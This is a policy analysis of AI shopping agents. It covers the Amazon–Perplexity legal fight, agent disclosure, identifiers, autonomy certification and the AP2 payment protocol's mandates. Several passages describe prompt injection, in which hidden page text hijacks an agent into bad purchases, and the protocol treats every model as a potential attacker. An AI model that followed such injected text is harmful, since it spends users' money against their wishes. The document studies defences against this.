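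In a footnote they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. Those terms require agents to identify themselves, so a customer who sends an undeclared agent may be breaching a contract even if nobody has violated the CFAA. A contract claim can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. The data company hiQ, which copied public LinkedIn profiles, won a CFAA ruling against LinkedIn in 2022. The district court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

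Amazon would presumably rather sue Perplexity than its own customers. But Mike Masnick of the website Techdirt, whom HaystackID cites, expects frustrated platforms to pursue users, as the recording industry once did. Amazon could also try other claims against Perplexity, such as interference with its property or contracts.

Agents that run in the cloud are in a different position, because their makers' servers may contact a website directly. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid such connections. The judges also left open the possibility of a different result if a developer had more control over its agent or the agent had more autonomy.

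The maker's legal risk is therefore a poor guide to how closely a person supervises the agent. An agent on a traveller's laptop could look for fares all night with nobody watching, and every request would still come from the traveller's machine. A cloud agent might contact the airline from its maker's servers while the traveller follows each step. The court's reasoning probably puts the cloud agent's maker at greater risk under the CFAA, even though a person is supervising that agent more closely.

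*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Meta's Muse from its store and, in September, filed an amended complaint alleging that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the Ninth Circuit. The ruling relies heavily on how Comet works, so new evidence about Perplexity's servers could change the outcome.

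### Research that has to look ordinary

Some investigations would fail if the software announced itself, because a retailer that recognised the tool could show it a more flattering page. The Markup, a non-profit news site, used crawlers to examine whether Amazon put its own brands above better-rated competitors in search results. According to a letter from EFF and 17 other groups urging New York's governor to oppose the state's crawler bill, the crawlers identified themselves as ordinary Firefox browsers so that Amazon would return the pages a normal shopper sees. ProPublica's reporters simulated a customer without a Prime subscription and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers.

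Discrimination researchers use similar methods. In one study, researchers used browser automation to send Airbnb hosts inquiries from guests who were identical except for their names. Hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than guests with distinctively white ones.

Secrecy also had a drawback in the Airbnb study, because hosts spent time answering guests who were never going to come. They were in the same position as the guesthouse owner who haggles with an agent. If an AI agent ran such a study in the EU today, it would probably have to identify itself to the hosts, which would ruin the experiment. An exemption for research would be more sensible than letting every shopping agent conceal that it is an AI, but someone would have to decide who qualifies, and it should not be the company under investigation.

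Companies have already used legal threats against unwelcome research. The ACLU cites a survey of 167 researchers that found more than 100 studies of the social network X had changed, stalled or ended. More than half of those interviewed mentioned fear of a lawsuit. The survey did not cover disclosure, but a researcher is easier to sue if their software gives a name on every visit.

NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group, objects more broadly that New York's bill would also cover search indexing and security scanning. Security scanning is the stronger example, because a search engine's crawler can usually announce itself without harming the index. By contrast, EFF's Privacy Badger, which blocks online trackers, relies on anonymous crawling to find them, and a site that knew the crawler was coming could hide them.

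### Accessibility and anonymity

EFF argued in its brief that Amazon's reading of the CFAA would let websites forbid password managers and screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. In 2020 Facebook threatened the makers of a small browser that let people customise how they saw the site. For someone who can't use a mouse, an agent that clicks on request may do much the same job as accessibility software. Requiring that person to declare the agent could hint that they have a disability.

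This argument is stronger against banning tools than against naming them. The label "AI agent" reveals little about a person's health if millions of other people use agents for convenience. But if a site then blocks everything that carries the label, as Amazon wanted to do with the Assistant, it hurts disabled users.

The case for anonymity is stronger, because people can read most of the web without giving a name, and requiring agents to identify themselves could end that for anyone who reads through software. The Internet Archive (2026), which preserves copies of web pages, warns that such a requirement would let sites block or retaliate against archivists, journalists and researchers. It also objects to the bill's subpoena power, which publishers could use without first showing wrongdoing.

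If agents must name their operators, how much anonymity a user loses depends on who runs the agent. When a company runs agents for a million people, its name reveals almost nothing about any one of them. But a user who runs an agent on a home computer is also its operator, so the rule would identify that user. Pseudonymous identifiers could reduce this problem by letting a site recognise an agent without learning who owns it.

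### Server load, fraud and the right to refuse

Of the practical arguments for disclosure, opponents most readily accept the one about server load. The Internet Archive says that aggressive, anonymous bots strain its own servers as well as publishers' and Wikipedia's, but it and EFF reply that identifying a crawler does not reduce the load it creates. A site can limit how many pages any visitor fetches in a minute without knowing who the visitor is. Such limits work well against a single badly written program, but less well against an operator that spreads its requests over thousands of network addresses. Knowing that those requests all came from one company would help the site, but such an operator is also the least likely to declare itself honestly.

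Fraud checks give a seller a better reason to want disclosure. Shops look for unusual behaviour to catch thieves who have taken over an account, and an undeclared agent that clicks quickly through a checkout may look like a thief. If the shop relaxes its checks to let agents through, thieves' software gets through more easily too. An honest declaration would help the shop tell them apart, although a thief can make the same declaration. Amazon's weak evidence in court doesn't refute the general concern, but it suggests that sellers should have to demonstrate a risk before using it to exclude a competitor's product.

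The last dispute is over who sets the terms. A seller that can recognise agents can refuse them, as United has, or charge them more to make up for the advertising that a person would have seen. EFF points out that companies have used the CFAA against comparison-shopping tools for decades, citing a 2004 ruling in Southwest Airlines' case against the fare-search company Farechase. Agents can compare many shops at once, which gives a large retailer a reason to keep them out.

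Publishers object to this view because they lose advertising when an agent reads for someone, and they can't negotiate a price with a visitor they can't identify. David Donovan of the New York State Broadcasters Association complained that some bots announce their presence "while many do not", according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* (2026).

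Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, sees merit on both sides in his comments on McCarthy's article. He asks why the law should not back Amazon's clearly stated wishes. He also expects website operators to overuse any power to enforce such wishes, and ordinary people could face legal trouble if they had to check for permission before visiting each site. The risk of being turned away is probably the best practical reason for an agent not to identify itself. But it justifies silence only if sellers should not be free to turn agents away, and many people who dislike Amazon's conduct would still let a small shop choose its customers.

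### When the user is away

The tool argument is most convincing when the user is closely involved. Perplexity itself told the court that the Assistant cannot operate wholly independently and relies on the user's direction. A user who asks for a particular suitcase and watches the agent buy it is using a tool in nearly the ordinary sense. The argument is weaker when a user says in May "book me a week in Lisbon when the fares look good" and hears nothing until August, because that user has left the decision to the agent. If the airline has a question about the booking in July, there may be nobody who knows the booking exists.

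The comparison with accessibility software also weakens when an agent runs unattended, because a screen reader's user is present while it runs. So does the claim that an agent burdens a site no more than its user would. A traveller might look at three airlines' sites in an evening, while an agent that checks 30 sites every hour for a week makes 5,040 visits to buy one ticket.

The research and anonymity arguments depend less on a person supervising the agent. The Markup's crawlers did not need a reporter present, and they had to look like ordinary browsers however long they ran. A reader who wants to keep an illness private has the same reason to stay anonymous when an agent fetches the medical articles overnight.

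## The view that agents should carry identifiers describing their properties

An airline that knows its buyer is an AI agent may still not know which agent it is, whether it has caused trouble elsewhere or whom to call if it books the same seat twice. Supporters of agent identifiers want each agent to carry a label that leads to this information. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares the label to an aircraft's tail number, which lets an inspector look up the history of that aircraft and facts about all aircraft of its type.

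### Why the label belongs to an instance

In this proposal the identifier belongs to an instance, which is roughly one chat session, made up of a particular user and the history of that user's exchanges with the system. A seller deals with one session at a time, and two sessions with the same model can behave differently. One traveller might ask for a fair price while another tells the agent to lie about being a student. In another session, the agent may have read a web page with hidden instructions that took it over, an attack known as prompt injection. A label for the model would be identical in all these cases.

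Existing labels don't identify each agent to everyone it deals with. A user account separates one customer's activity from another's, but it doesn't separate the activities of two agents working for the same customer. A hotel site can recognise an agent by the access token it issued, but an airline can't use that token to recognise the same agent.

Chan and colleagues describe an agent that recommends films and products, malfunctions and floods several discussion forums with messages. Each forum can block it, but the agent can continue elsewhere. If all the forums had received the same identifier, the deployer would get several complaints about one instance and could shut it down. In another example, a user's agent creates sub-agents at several companies to make scam phone calls. The police could follow links from each sub-agent's identifier to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues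 concede that investigators might find the user anyway through network addresses, but more slowly.

### An entry for the ticket-buying agent

The label consists of an identifier, which is a string that names the system and the instance, and attributes, which can be any information about the instance or others like it. The paper tentatively suggests starting with three attributes: a system card, which describes the system and its test results; a database of incidents involving the system; and links to the instances that created this one or that it created. It also discusses others, including the deployer's name and, in high-stakes settings, the user's identity. Deployers could hide some attributes from sellers and still show them to the authorities.

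The table shows, with invented entries, what an airline might find for the agent buying the $240 ticket. The first six fields follow the paper, and the last two are additions.

| Field | Possible entry | Does it concern autonomy or supervision? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | travelbot-3.1:81f2c | No |
| Deployer | The company that runs the agent | No |
| System card | Link to a description of version 3.1 and its test results | Indirectly, if it describes which actions need approval |
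| Incidents | Two duplicate bookings by this version in October | No |
| Related instances | The general assistant that started this agent | Indirectly, because it shows that the request came from another agent |
| User's identity | Hidden from the airline | No |
| Autonomy level (added) | Level 4 at most | Yes, autonomy |
| Supervision status (added) | Traveller not currently reviewing | Yes, supervision |

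A deployer could fairly easily add an autonomy level to an agent's identifier, but it would have to update the supervision status each time the traveller started or stopped supervising the agent.

Cruz's *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (2026) comes closest to proposing a field for human supervision. It covers the access tokens that agents present to online services, and lets a token list actions, such as making a payment, that need a person's approval. An airline reading the token would learn that someone should approve the payment, but not whether anyone had. Cruz leaves enforcement to the service that receives the request or to the software that coordinates the agent.

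### Who would issue identifiers, and who would ask for them

Chan and colleagues expect deployers to issue most identifiers, because a deployer can usually tell when a user starts a new session. The deployer could sign the entry so the airline could check its origin. Others could also contribute. An auditor, for example, might check a session for prompt injection and add a certificate if it found none, but it would then see the whole conversation. Chan and colleagues do not settle how people who run agents on their own computers would get identifiers. They suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues the certificates websites use for secure connections.

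An agent's user has little reason to volunteer an identifier that makes it easier to complain about the agent, so demand for identifiers would have to come from others. Governments want to trace fraud and could require banks to collect identifiers. Online services want to exclude abusive agents and could limit requests from agents without identifiers. Businesses and individuals might refuse to deal with a hijacked agent, or have their software do so.

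Chan and colleagues recommend starting with large financial transactions and with services that let agents contact people, such as telephone networks. Identifiers take effort to build and create privacy risks, and their wider effects are uncertain, so it makes sense to start where an untraceable agent could do the most damage. Even there, the researchers favour limited experiments in which agents without identifiers can still use a service, perhaps more slowly.

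### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues have a proposal that would fill in the autonomy field. An autonomy certificate is a digital document that gives the highest of their five levels at which an agent can operate, for a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and working environment. It would work as follows:

1. The developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent, set up privately for testing. It also submits an "autonomy case", which is an argument, with evidence, that the agent will behave at a certain level and no higher.
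2. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, runs its own private tests of that argument.
3. If the agent passes, the body issues a certificate for that level. If it fails, the developer has to revise the agent or the case.
4. The developer keeps the certificate with the agent's other published details, where other developers and agents can read it.

Feng and colleagues suggest that developers could use certificates to assess risks more precisely, for example by testing long-term planning more rigorously in an agent certified at level 4 or 5. Developers could also use them to design better safety frameworks and to choose agents that work well together. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of only level 5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer it. An airline's sales agent could also use certificates.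 If the traveller's agent is certified only up to level 3, it will probably need to consult the traveller about an unexpected change, so the sales agent might hold the fare for an hour. A level 5 certificate is less informative, because an agent that may act alone can still choose to consult the traveller.

Any change to the agent's technical specifications or environment can invalidate the certificate. Examples include giving the agent a new tool that can alter a database or moving it from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer would then have to repeat the certification process, although the outside body could handle minor updates faster.

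Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The tester first gives the agent a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, the tester repeats the tasks while offering approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent succeeds. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

This method partly confuses autonomy with competence, which Feng and colleagues otherwise carefully separate. An agent that never asks permission but often botches bookings would fail the unassisted round, and could receive a lower level than an equally independent agent that books well. That lower level would reassure a seller when it should warn them. The certifier should therefore also test whether the agent can complete a purchase without asking anyone, even if it buys the wrong ticket.

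### Scoring autonomy from code

Running every agent through such tests would be expensive. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) instead tried reading the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. They rated each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. The two impact attributes are what actions the system can take and how far its environment confines it. The three oversight attributes are how freely its component agents interact, whether they consult a person, and whether anyone can monitor them.

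Much of the rating comes from a few settings that a researcher can search for, such as AutoGen's "human_input_mode". If this is set to "always", an agent asks for a person's input after every step, and if it is set to "never", the agent doesn't wait for anyone once it has started. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy rating on this attribute, and eight got it for their actions, mostly because they could run arbitrary code.

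Three researchers scored the applications and agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.65 for whether agents consult a person but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add custom tools that are hard to assess.

Inspecting an agent's code takes few resources and can't cause an accident, because nobody has to run the agent. It also showed how much defaults matter, since most developers kept the oversight settings that AutoGen supplied. However, one application, Composio, consistently switched off the protected container in which agents' code would normally run.

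The settings can be misleading, however. An agent set to "always" may continue after a delay if its developer has configured an automatic reply, so the strictest setting doesn't guarantee that a person responded. One component may consult a user at every turn while directing several others that consult nobody. An application may also keep detailed logs that only its developers read. Cihon and colleagues are unsure how to compare an agent that needs approval after each mouse click with one that asks only after trying several search tools.

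Feng and colleagues regard code inspection as a useful preliminary check, but one that can't capture how users and agents interact in practice. Inspection also requires the code, which an airline won't have for most commercial agents. A certifier could ask the developer for it, so inspection probably suits certification better than a check at purchase.

### Tying an agent to a person without naming them

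In the online publication AI Frontiers, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe an identifier for agents that would avoid the loss of privacy from naming the user to every website. The proposal came out of a workshop that August with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and elsewhere. An agent would register with a third party, which would record the person or company legally responsible for it and issue a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". An airline selling a ticket through the agent would see the identifier but not the name. If something went wrong, the airline could ask the registry to trace the identifier to whoever is responsible.

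In identity systems, "pairwise" usually means that each counterparty sees a different identifier for the same agent, so two sellers can't match their records. Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a licence plate, but a plate looks the same to everyone. A truly pairwise identifier would protect the traveller better, but it would also make it harder to deal with the malfunctioning agent that Chan and colleagues describe. If three forums complained about that agent, each would have a different identifier for it, and only the registry could tell that the complaints concerned one agent.

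The registry would also hold an "agent profile". Its standard fields would include the models inside the agent, the tests they had undergone, the agent's provider and principal, and what the agent may do and who approved it. The standard fields do not include autonomy level or supervision status, but other fields can be added.

Checks would be optional and depend on the risk. A seller of a cheap ticket might ignore identity or confirm only that the identifier exists, while a bank handling a large transfer could ask for proof of authority or the principal's name. A neutral third party could keep the most sensitive data in escrow and release it only through legal process after an agent caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start with existing and proposed technical standards, without a new law or government body.

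### Registries

Several engineers have submitted drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an individual draft like these, and it has no official standing. It expires after six months unless someone updates it. Cruz's was due to expire in August 2026. The drafts also differ on what a registry should prove. Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, would give each agent a permanent identifier and does not require a human operator behind it. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Identifier Chain*, would have every agent carry a second identifier that leads to the legal identity of its owner. Narvaneni and Ravi (2026), in *The agent URI Scheme and Verifiable Agent Identity*, do not use a registry. Instead, an agent's name leads to a web page that lists its public keys and operator. A seller can verify that the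 agent holds one of the keys, but the operator's name is unverified.

In June 2026 Estonia announced that it would give agents ID numbers so that people need not hand software their entire digital identity (Stan, 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). The draft plan would link each "agent code" to a person in a shared register, where the authorities could check whom an agent was acting for. The government has since narrowed the plan to one agent per individual, with none for companies at first. Experts have warned that the register could create security risks and fail to meet its goals (Daily Baltic, 2026, *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous*). In the United States, Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents (CBS News, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*).

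### Copies and forks

Critics can object that an identifier assumes there is a stable thing to identify. Unlike a person, software can split in two during a negotiation. A user who asks a chatbot to regenerate an answer and then continues from both versions creates two instances with a shared past. Software can also merge two instances into one. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

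Chan and colleagues would give each branch or merged agent a new identifier, linked to those of the agents it came from. A seller dealing with a copy could then find out whether the original had caused an incident. Users could get around this by pasting an old conversation into a new session, which would start with no recorded incidents. A deployer could look for such copies by comparing a user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues consider this too intrusive for anything but high-stakes uses.

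Drake would counter mass copying by making identities scarce. At the two highest levels of assurance, each identity needs its own physical security device, such as the security chip in many computers, so a thousand identities would normally require a thousand devices. Agents that exist only as software can still register at a lower level, where copying remains easy. The levels describe only how strong the proof of identity is, so an agent at the highest level can still behave badly.

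How much copying matters depends on what the seller wants. An airline seeking compensation for a false booking needs to reach the person or company responsible, so it matters little which copy of the agent made the booking. Copying is a bigger problem for an airline that relies on an agent's own record of good behaviour.

### Settings that change after certification

Users of some agents can switch off approvals with a keystroke, and developers update their products constantly. A developer who changed an agent's model, prompts or tools every week would have to renew its certificate every week. It is also unclear whether a browser agent enters a new environment each time it visits a new website.

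Part of the reply is that the certificate sets a maximum level of autonomy. If the outside body tests the most permissive mode a user can choose, a user who switches to a stricter mode stays within the certificate. But a product with even one level 5 mode would need a level 5 certificate for all its users, including a traveller who approves every click.

Identifiers could help parties keep track of updates to an agent. Chan and colleagues propose changing the system's part of the identifier whenever the underlying model changes, so that an airline could check that a certificate covers the version it is dealing with. This works only if the deployer keeps its records current. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card. A user who runs open-source software at home can also change its settings without updating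 the identifier.

### A record of what everyone's agents do

An identifier can expose the agent's user even if it doesn't contain a name. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could record the identifiers they encounter, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people between websites. An agent that handled someone's shopping, travel and medical appointments for a year would leave a detailed record. Businesses and political campaigns could use that record to influence the agent, and services could turn away groups of users whose agents resembled those of past fraudsters. The deployer's database, which links identifiers to accounts, would also be a target for hackers and governments.

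Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what that means for the people they act for. She wrote after an IETF meeting where identifying agents was a recurring theme. If the purpose is to make someone pay for damage, an airline, for example, needs a way to reach that person after a problem, but not a permanent history of the agent's travels.

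The designers of registries have tried to limit what any one party can see. An earlier version of Drake's draft described the registry as "a birth certificate office, not a police department" that would record an agent's existence and leave others to monitor its behaviour. But Drake also wants identifiers to be permanent, which would let those monitoring an agent build up a lifelong record of it. Pairwise identifiers and escrow offer better protection against curious sellers, but less against a government that can order the registry to open its files, because the registry has to know who is responsible for each agent.

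### Agents that carry no identifier

Someone who builds an agent to commit fraud will not register it honestly. Hadfield and colleagues point out that investigators eventually traced the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to OpenAI. But Hadfield and colleagues worry that criminals would hide their involvement better, or that an agent with no human principal might run on poorly monitored computers.

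Supporters reply that identifiers can work even if bad agents don't have them, as long as services treat unidentified agents with more suspicion. A telephone company could refuse to connect an unidentified agent, and a website could limit it to a few requests a minute. Chan and colleagues compare this to the spread of secure websites, which became the norm without central enforcement once browsers began to warn people about insecure ones.

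A browser can easily tell that a website has no valid certificate, but an airline may not be able to tell an agent without an identifier from a person. If the airline restricts everyone without an identifier, it also restricts human customers. The paper suggests that visitors who fail a CAPTCHA, a test meant to separate people from software, might have to present an identifier, but it accepts that software is getting better at passing. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that people may then face the nuisance of proving that they are not agents. Banks and phone companies can enforce an identifier requirement more easily than an airline's public website can, because they often know who their customers are before serving them.

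## The view that proof of authority matters more than a description of the agent

Airlines want to know that the cardholder authorised the payment and who bears the loss if not. They don't ask how clever the customer is or who helped them choose the flight. Payment companies apply the same reasoning to agents. If the airline can prove that the traveller agreed to buy the $240 ticket, it has little need to know the agent's autonomy level or past incidents. Even a detailed description of the agent won't help the airline if the traveller never agreed and the bank takes the money back.

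Proof of authority avoids some of the problems with identifiers and certificates. It applies to one purchase, so it doesn't go out of date when a developer updates the agent, and the agent doesn't have to carry it from site to site.

South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, gave an early account of the idea. Under authenticated delegation, a website can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has permitted specific actions. The user creates a digital authorisation, which the agent presents to a website or another agent. South and colleagues compare this to letting a calendar app read a user's events, but think agents need more care because they are more capable and act more freely. The scheme has to work for agents on home computers as well as those run by companies.

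Their list does not include autonomy or supervision. An agent that asks its user about everything and one that never asks would look the same to the website if both had the same permissions.

### Who does what in the Agent Payments Protocol

The most detailed version of this view is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules for purchases by agents that Google announced in September 2025 and updated to version 0.2 in April 2026. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, existing payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. If an agent clicks instead, those systems can't show whether the user authorised that purchase, whether it matches what the user wanted, or who is accountable if it doesn't.

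AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model involved in a purchase, including the user's own agent, as a potential attacker. The protocol limits what the agent can buy and leaves the identification of trustworthy agents to other systems, such as Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which authenticates agents to merchants.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification, divides the work among five roles:

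- The shopping agent finds the ticket, puts the booking together and makes the purchase.
- The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, holds the traveller's means of payment and releases it for approved purchases.
- The merchant, here the airline, sets the price and terms and provides the seat.
- The merchant payment processor takes the payment on the airline's behalf.
- The trusted surface is a screen that shows the traveller what they are about to authorise and records their consent.

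The designers expect a language model to run the shopping agent, and they allow one to handle communication for the merchant, the processor and the credential provider. They forbid one on the trusted surface, because a hijacked model controlling that screen could show the traveller a $240 ticket and obtain a signature for one costing $420. Every role must also use ordinary code with fixed rules, not a language model, to perform the protocol's checks.

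One company may play several or all five of the roles. The maker of a shopping agent could build the trusted surface into its own app, as long as no language model controls that part.

### Mandates and receipts

A mandate in AP2 is a signed record of what the user has authorised. Each purchase needs two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the traveller is buying and goes to the airline, which doesn't need the card details. The payment mandate covers how much the traveller is paying, to whom and with which card. It goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network, which doesn't need to know where the traveller is going.

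The two mandates are connected by a hash, a short string calculated from a document. Changing even one character of the document produces a different hash. The airline first signs a checkout, which lists the flight, the price and any terms. Both mandates contain the hash of that checkout, so a thief who stole the payment mandate could not use it to buy something else.

A mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorises one exact purchase. An open mandate contains limits, which AP2 calls constraints, and the public key of the agent that may act within them. Sellers and payment companies always receive closed mandates. If the agent bought the ticket while the user was away, they also receive the open mandates that allowed the purchase.

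When the traveller is present, the purchase works as follows, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent assembles the booking, and the airline signs the checkout.
2. The agent drafts closed checkout and payment mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows the purchase to the traveller, confirms who they are, for example with a fingerprint, and signs both mandates with the traveller's key.
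4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the airline, which compares the mandate with the checkout it signed.
6. The processor checks the payment mandate and takes the payment.

The purchase takes longer when the traveller is away, because the approval comes first:

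1. The agent drafts open mandates containing the traveller's limits, an expiry time and the agent's public key.
2. The traveller approves these on the trusted surface, which signs them, and then leaves.
3. The agent finds a ticket, and the airline signs the checkout.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for that ticket and signs them with its own key.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks the signatures and tests the purchase against each limit before returning a token.
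6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the airline, which carries out the same kind of checks, and the processor takes the payment.

In both cases, the airline and the processor finish by signing receipts. Each receipt contains the hash of the corresponding mandate and records whether the purchase succeeded. A failed check also produces a receipt, which includes the reason.

Receipts help stop an agent from using one authorisation twice. After presenting an open mandate, an agent may not present it again until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. This rule depends partly on the agent's own software, because AP2 permits payment companies to reject overlapping purchases but doesn't require them to. *Provable Authority* (2026) cites work by Lan and colleagues that enforces this more strictly, so a mandate works only once even if several requests arrive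 together.

### The signature shows whether a person approved

Sellers using AP2 work out from the signatures whether a human is supervising the agent, because the protocol has no field in which the agent declares this. The traveller approved the exact ticket if their key signed the closed mandate, but only the limits if the agent's key signed it under an open mandate.

This is far more precise than saying "a human is supervising", but it covers only a single moment. If the traveller signs open mandates and then watches every click, the seller still sees a "human not present" purchase.

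When the traveller is present, the airline may not learn that an agent was involved. According to the specification, an ordinary online checkout can often replace the mandates because the traveller approves the exact purchase. That suits people who think an agent is just the user's tool, but it leaves out the first item on South and colleagues' list, which is that the website can detect that it is dealing with an AI agent.

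The first version of AP2 relied on a label. It had a "cart mandate" for purchases made with the user present and an "intent mandate" for purchases made with the user absent. A separate payment mandate could go to the card network and the bank that issued the card. The original specification said this payment mandate must always state that an AI agent was involved and whether the user was present, but the sample payment mandate in the same document has no field for either.

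Version 0.2 drops the requirement. The fields in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include the payee, amount and card, but not the mode. An optional "risk data" field could carry it, and the documentation still lets companies add a note to the bank's transaction message that an agent was involved.

The signatures are better evidence than the label because software can wrongly fill in "human present", by mistake or on purpose, while an agent can't produce the traveller's signature without the traveller's key. But only a company that receives the mandates can read the signatures. Under version 0.2, the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the network check the payment mandate, but the issuing bank has no checking role. A bank that wants to treat unattended purchases more cautiously may therefore have to rely on someone else to identify them.

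### A $250 limit and a 24-hour expiry

Suppose the traveller wants a refundable ticket for Friday and will pay up to $250. At 9 a.m. on Monday the agent drafts open mandates that expire 24 hours later. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that leaves enough time for the task, and the example in its documentation expires after only an hour.

The $250 limit goes into the open payment mandate as an "amount range". The open checkout mandate lists the airlines the agent may use and the items it may buy. Version 0.2 identifies items by their catalogue numbers, so the traveller can't authorise "any flight on Friday". The agent has to search first and list suitable flights. The traveller approves the mandates and goes to work.

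The table shows what happens to four tickets the agent might find, and what would happen if the traveller were present. It assumes all four are on the approved list.

| Ticket | Traveller present | Traveller away |
|---|---|---|
| $240, refundable, Monday afternoon | Succeeds if the traveller approves it | Succeeds |
| $262, refundable, Monday afternoon | Succeeds if the traveller decides to pay the extra $12 | Fails, because it exceeds $250 |
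| $240, refundable, 10 a.m. on Tuesday | Succeeds if the traveller approves it | Fails, because the mandates expired an hour earlier |
| $240, non-refundable, Monday afternoon | Fails, because the traveller reads the terms and refuses | Succeeds |

The credential provider compares the $262 ticket price with the limit, refuses to release a payment token and returns a receipt with an error. The agent can't get past this check by arguing, even convincingly, that $262 is a good price. It can only ask the traveller to come back and approve the higher amount.

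The airline doesn't see the traveller's $250 limit in the checkout mandate. If it knew the limit, it might charge $249. In the first version of AP2, the merchant received the intent mandate, which included the buyer's budget in the specification's example. Under version 0.2, the airline could still learn the limit if it acted as its own payment processor. AP2 also lets the agent reveal only part of an open mandate. If the traveller approved three airlines, the agent can show each one only its own name.

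The non-refundable ticket passes because nothing in the mandates rules it out. Version 0.2 defines two constraints on what an agent may buy, one for merchants and one for items, and neither covers refunds. The airline's signed checkout may state that the ticket is non-refundable, but no check compares that statement with the traveller's wishes. The signed record looks the same whether the traveller forgot to mention refunds or the agent ignored what the traveller said about them.

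The first version could have recorded the preference, because its intent mandate allowed criteria such as refundability. The mandate also contained the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language, which the user signed. A sentence such as "a refundable ticket for Friday under $250" would have been useful evidence later. But software with fixed rules can't reliably check a sentence like that, and AP2's designers don't want a language model to do it. Version 0.2's constraints are narrower, but ordinary code can check them.

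One partial remedy is for the airline to give refundable and non-refundable tickets different catalogue numbers, so the agent can list only the refundable ones. Another is for companies to define new constraints, including one for refunds. A seller must treat any constraint it doesn't recognise as failed, so an airline with older software would reject the purchase or ask the traveller to approve it directly. This default is sensible, but it removes much of the convenience of using an agent.

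A cautious airline can also insist on hearing from the traveller. In an example from AP2's documentation, a user asks an agent for two concert tickets near the stage for up to $1,000. If three kinds of seat fit the description, the merchant can ask the user to choose, or it can sell the cheapest. The merchant has to weigh the risk of an unhappy customer against the risk of losing the sale while it waits for an answer.

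Any set of constraints still allows some bad purchases, and AP2's designers accept this. If hidden text on a web page leads the agent to buy the worst flight on the list for $249, the constraints don't prevent that, but they do prevent the agent from spending $2,490. This is probably good enough for a plane ticket, but it's less reassuring for a purchase such as a used car, where most of what matters is hard to express as a constraint.

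### When the agent's provider signs for the user

The signatures prove less if the key that signs as the user belongs to someone else. AP2 allows two arrangements, and only one requires the traveller to have a credential.

In the "User Credential" arrangement, an outside issuer that the airline trusts gives the traveller a digital credential, which the traveller might keep in a phone wallet. The airline relies on the issuer to ensure that the wallet signs only after the traveller consents. One credential works with any number of agents, and the airline doesn't have to know who made them.

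In the "Trusted Agent Provider" arrangement, the company that provides the agent shows the mandates to the traveller on its own trusted surface and signs them with its own key. The airline accepts the signature if the company is on its list of trusted providers. The company must prevent its agent from using the key without going through the trusted surface, but the protocol gives the airline no way to check this.

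With the provider list, the airline can verify only that the provider vouched for the traveller's approval, not that the traveller approved. A deployer's signed statement that "a human is supervising" has the same limitation, but the mandate is more useful because it names an exact ticket and price. The provider may control the agent, the agent's key, the screen and the key that signs for the user, so the difference between "human present" and "human not present" depends on the provider's honesty and competence.

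With the list, the airline also has to ask whose agent it is dealing with, a question this view was supposed to make unnecessary. It must decide which providers to trust, and a small airline will probably choose a few large companies. A traveller who runs an agent at home would then need a user credential or have to book by hand. The first version of AP2 relied on companies to keep such lists manually in the short term, until better ways of establishing trust appeared.

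The arrangement still has practical advantages, because it works for travellers who have no digital credential and doesn't require them to form a new relationship with an issuer. Sellers already rely on payment companies' word about many things they can't see. But a seller who wants evidence independent of the agent's maker should ask for a user credential.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard introduced a closely related scheme, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. It developed the scheme with Google and designed it to work with AP2 and with other protocols. According to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification, the evidence for a purchase consists of up to three layers:

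1. The credential provider signs a credential that links the cardholder to a key on the cardholder's device. It lasts about a year.
2. The device key signs either an exact purchase, which is valid for about 15 minutes, or a set of limits for an agent, which is valid for between 24 hours and 30 days.
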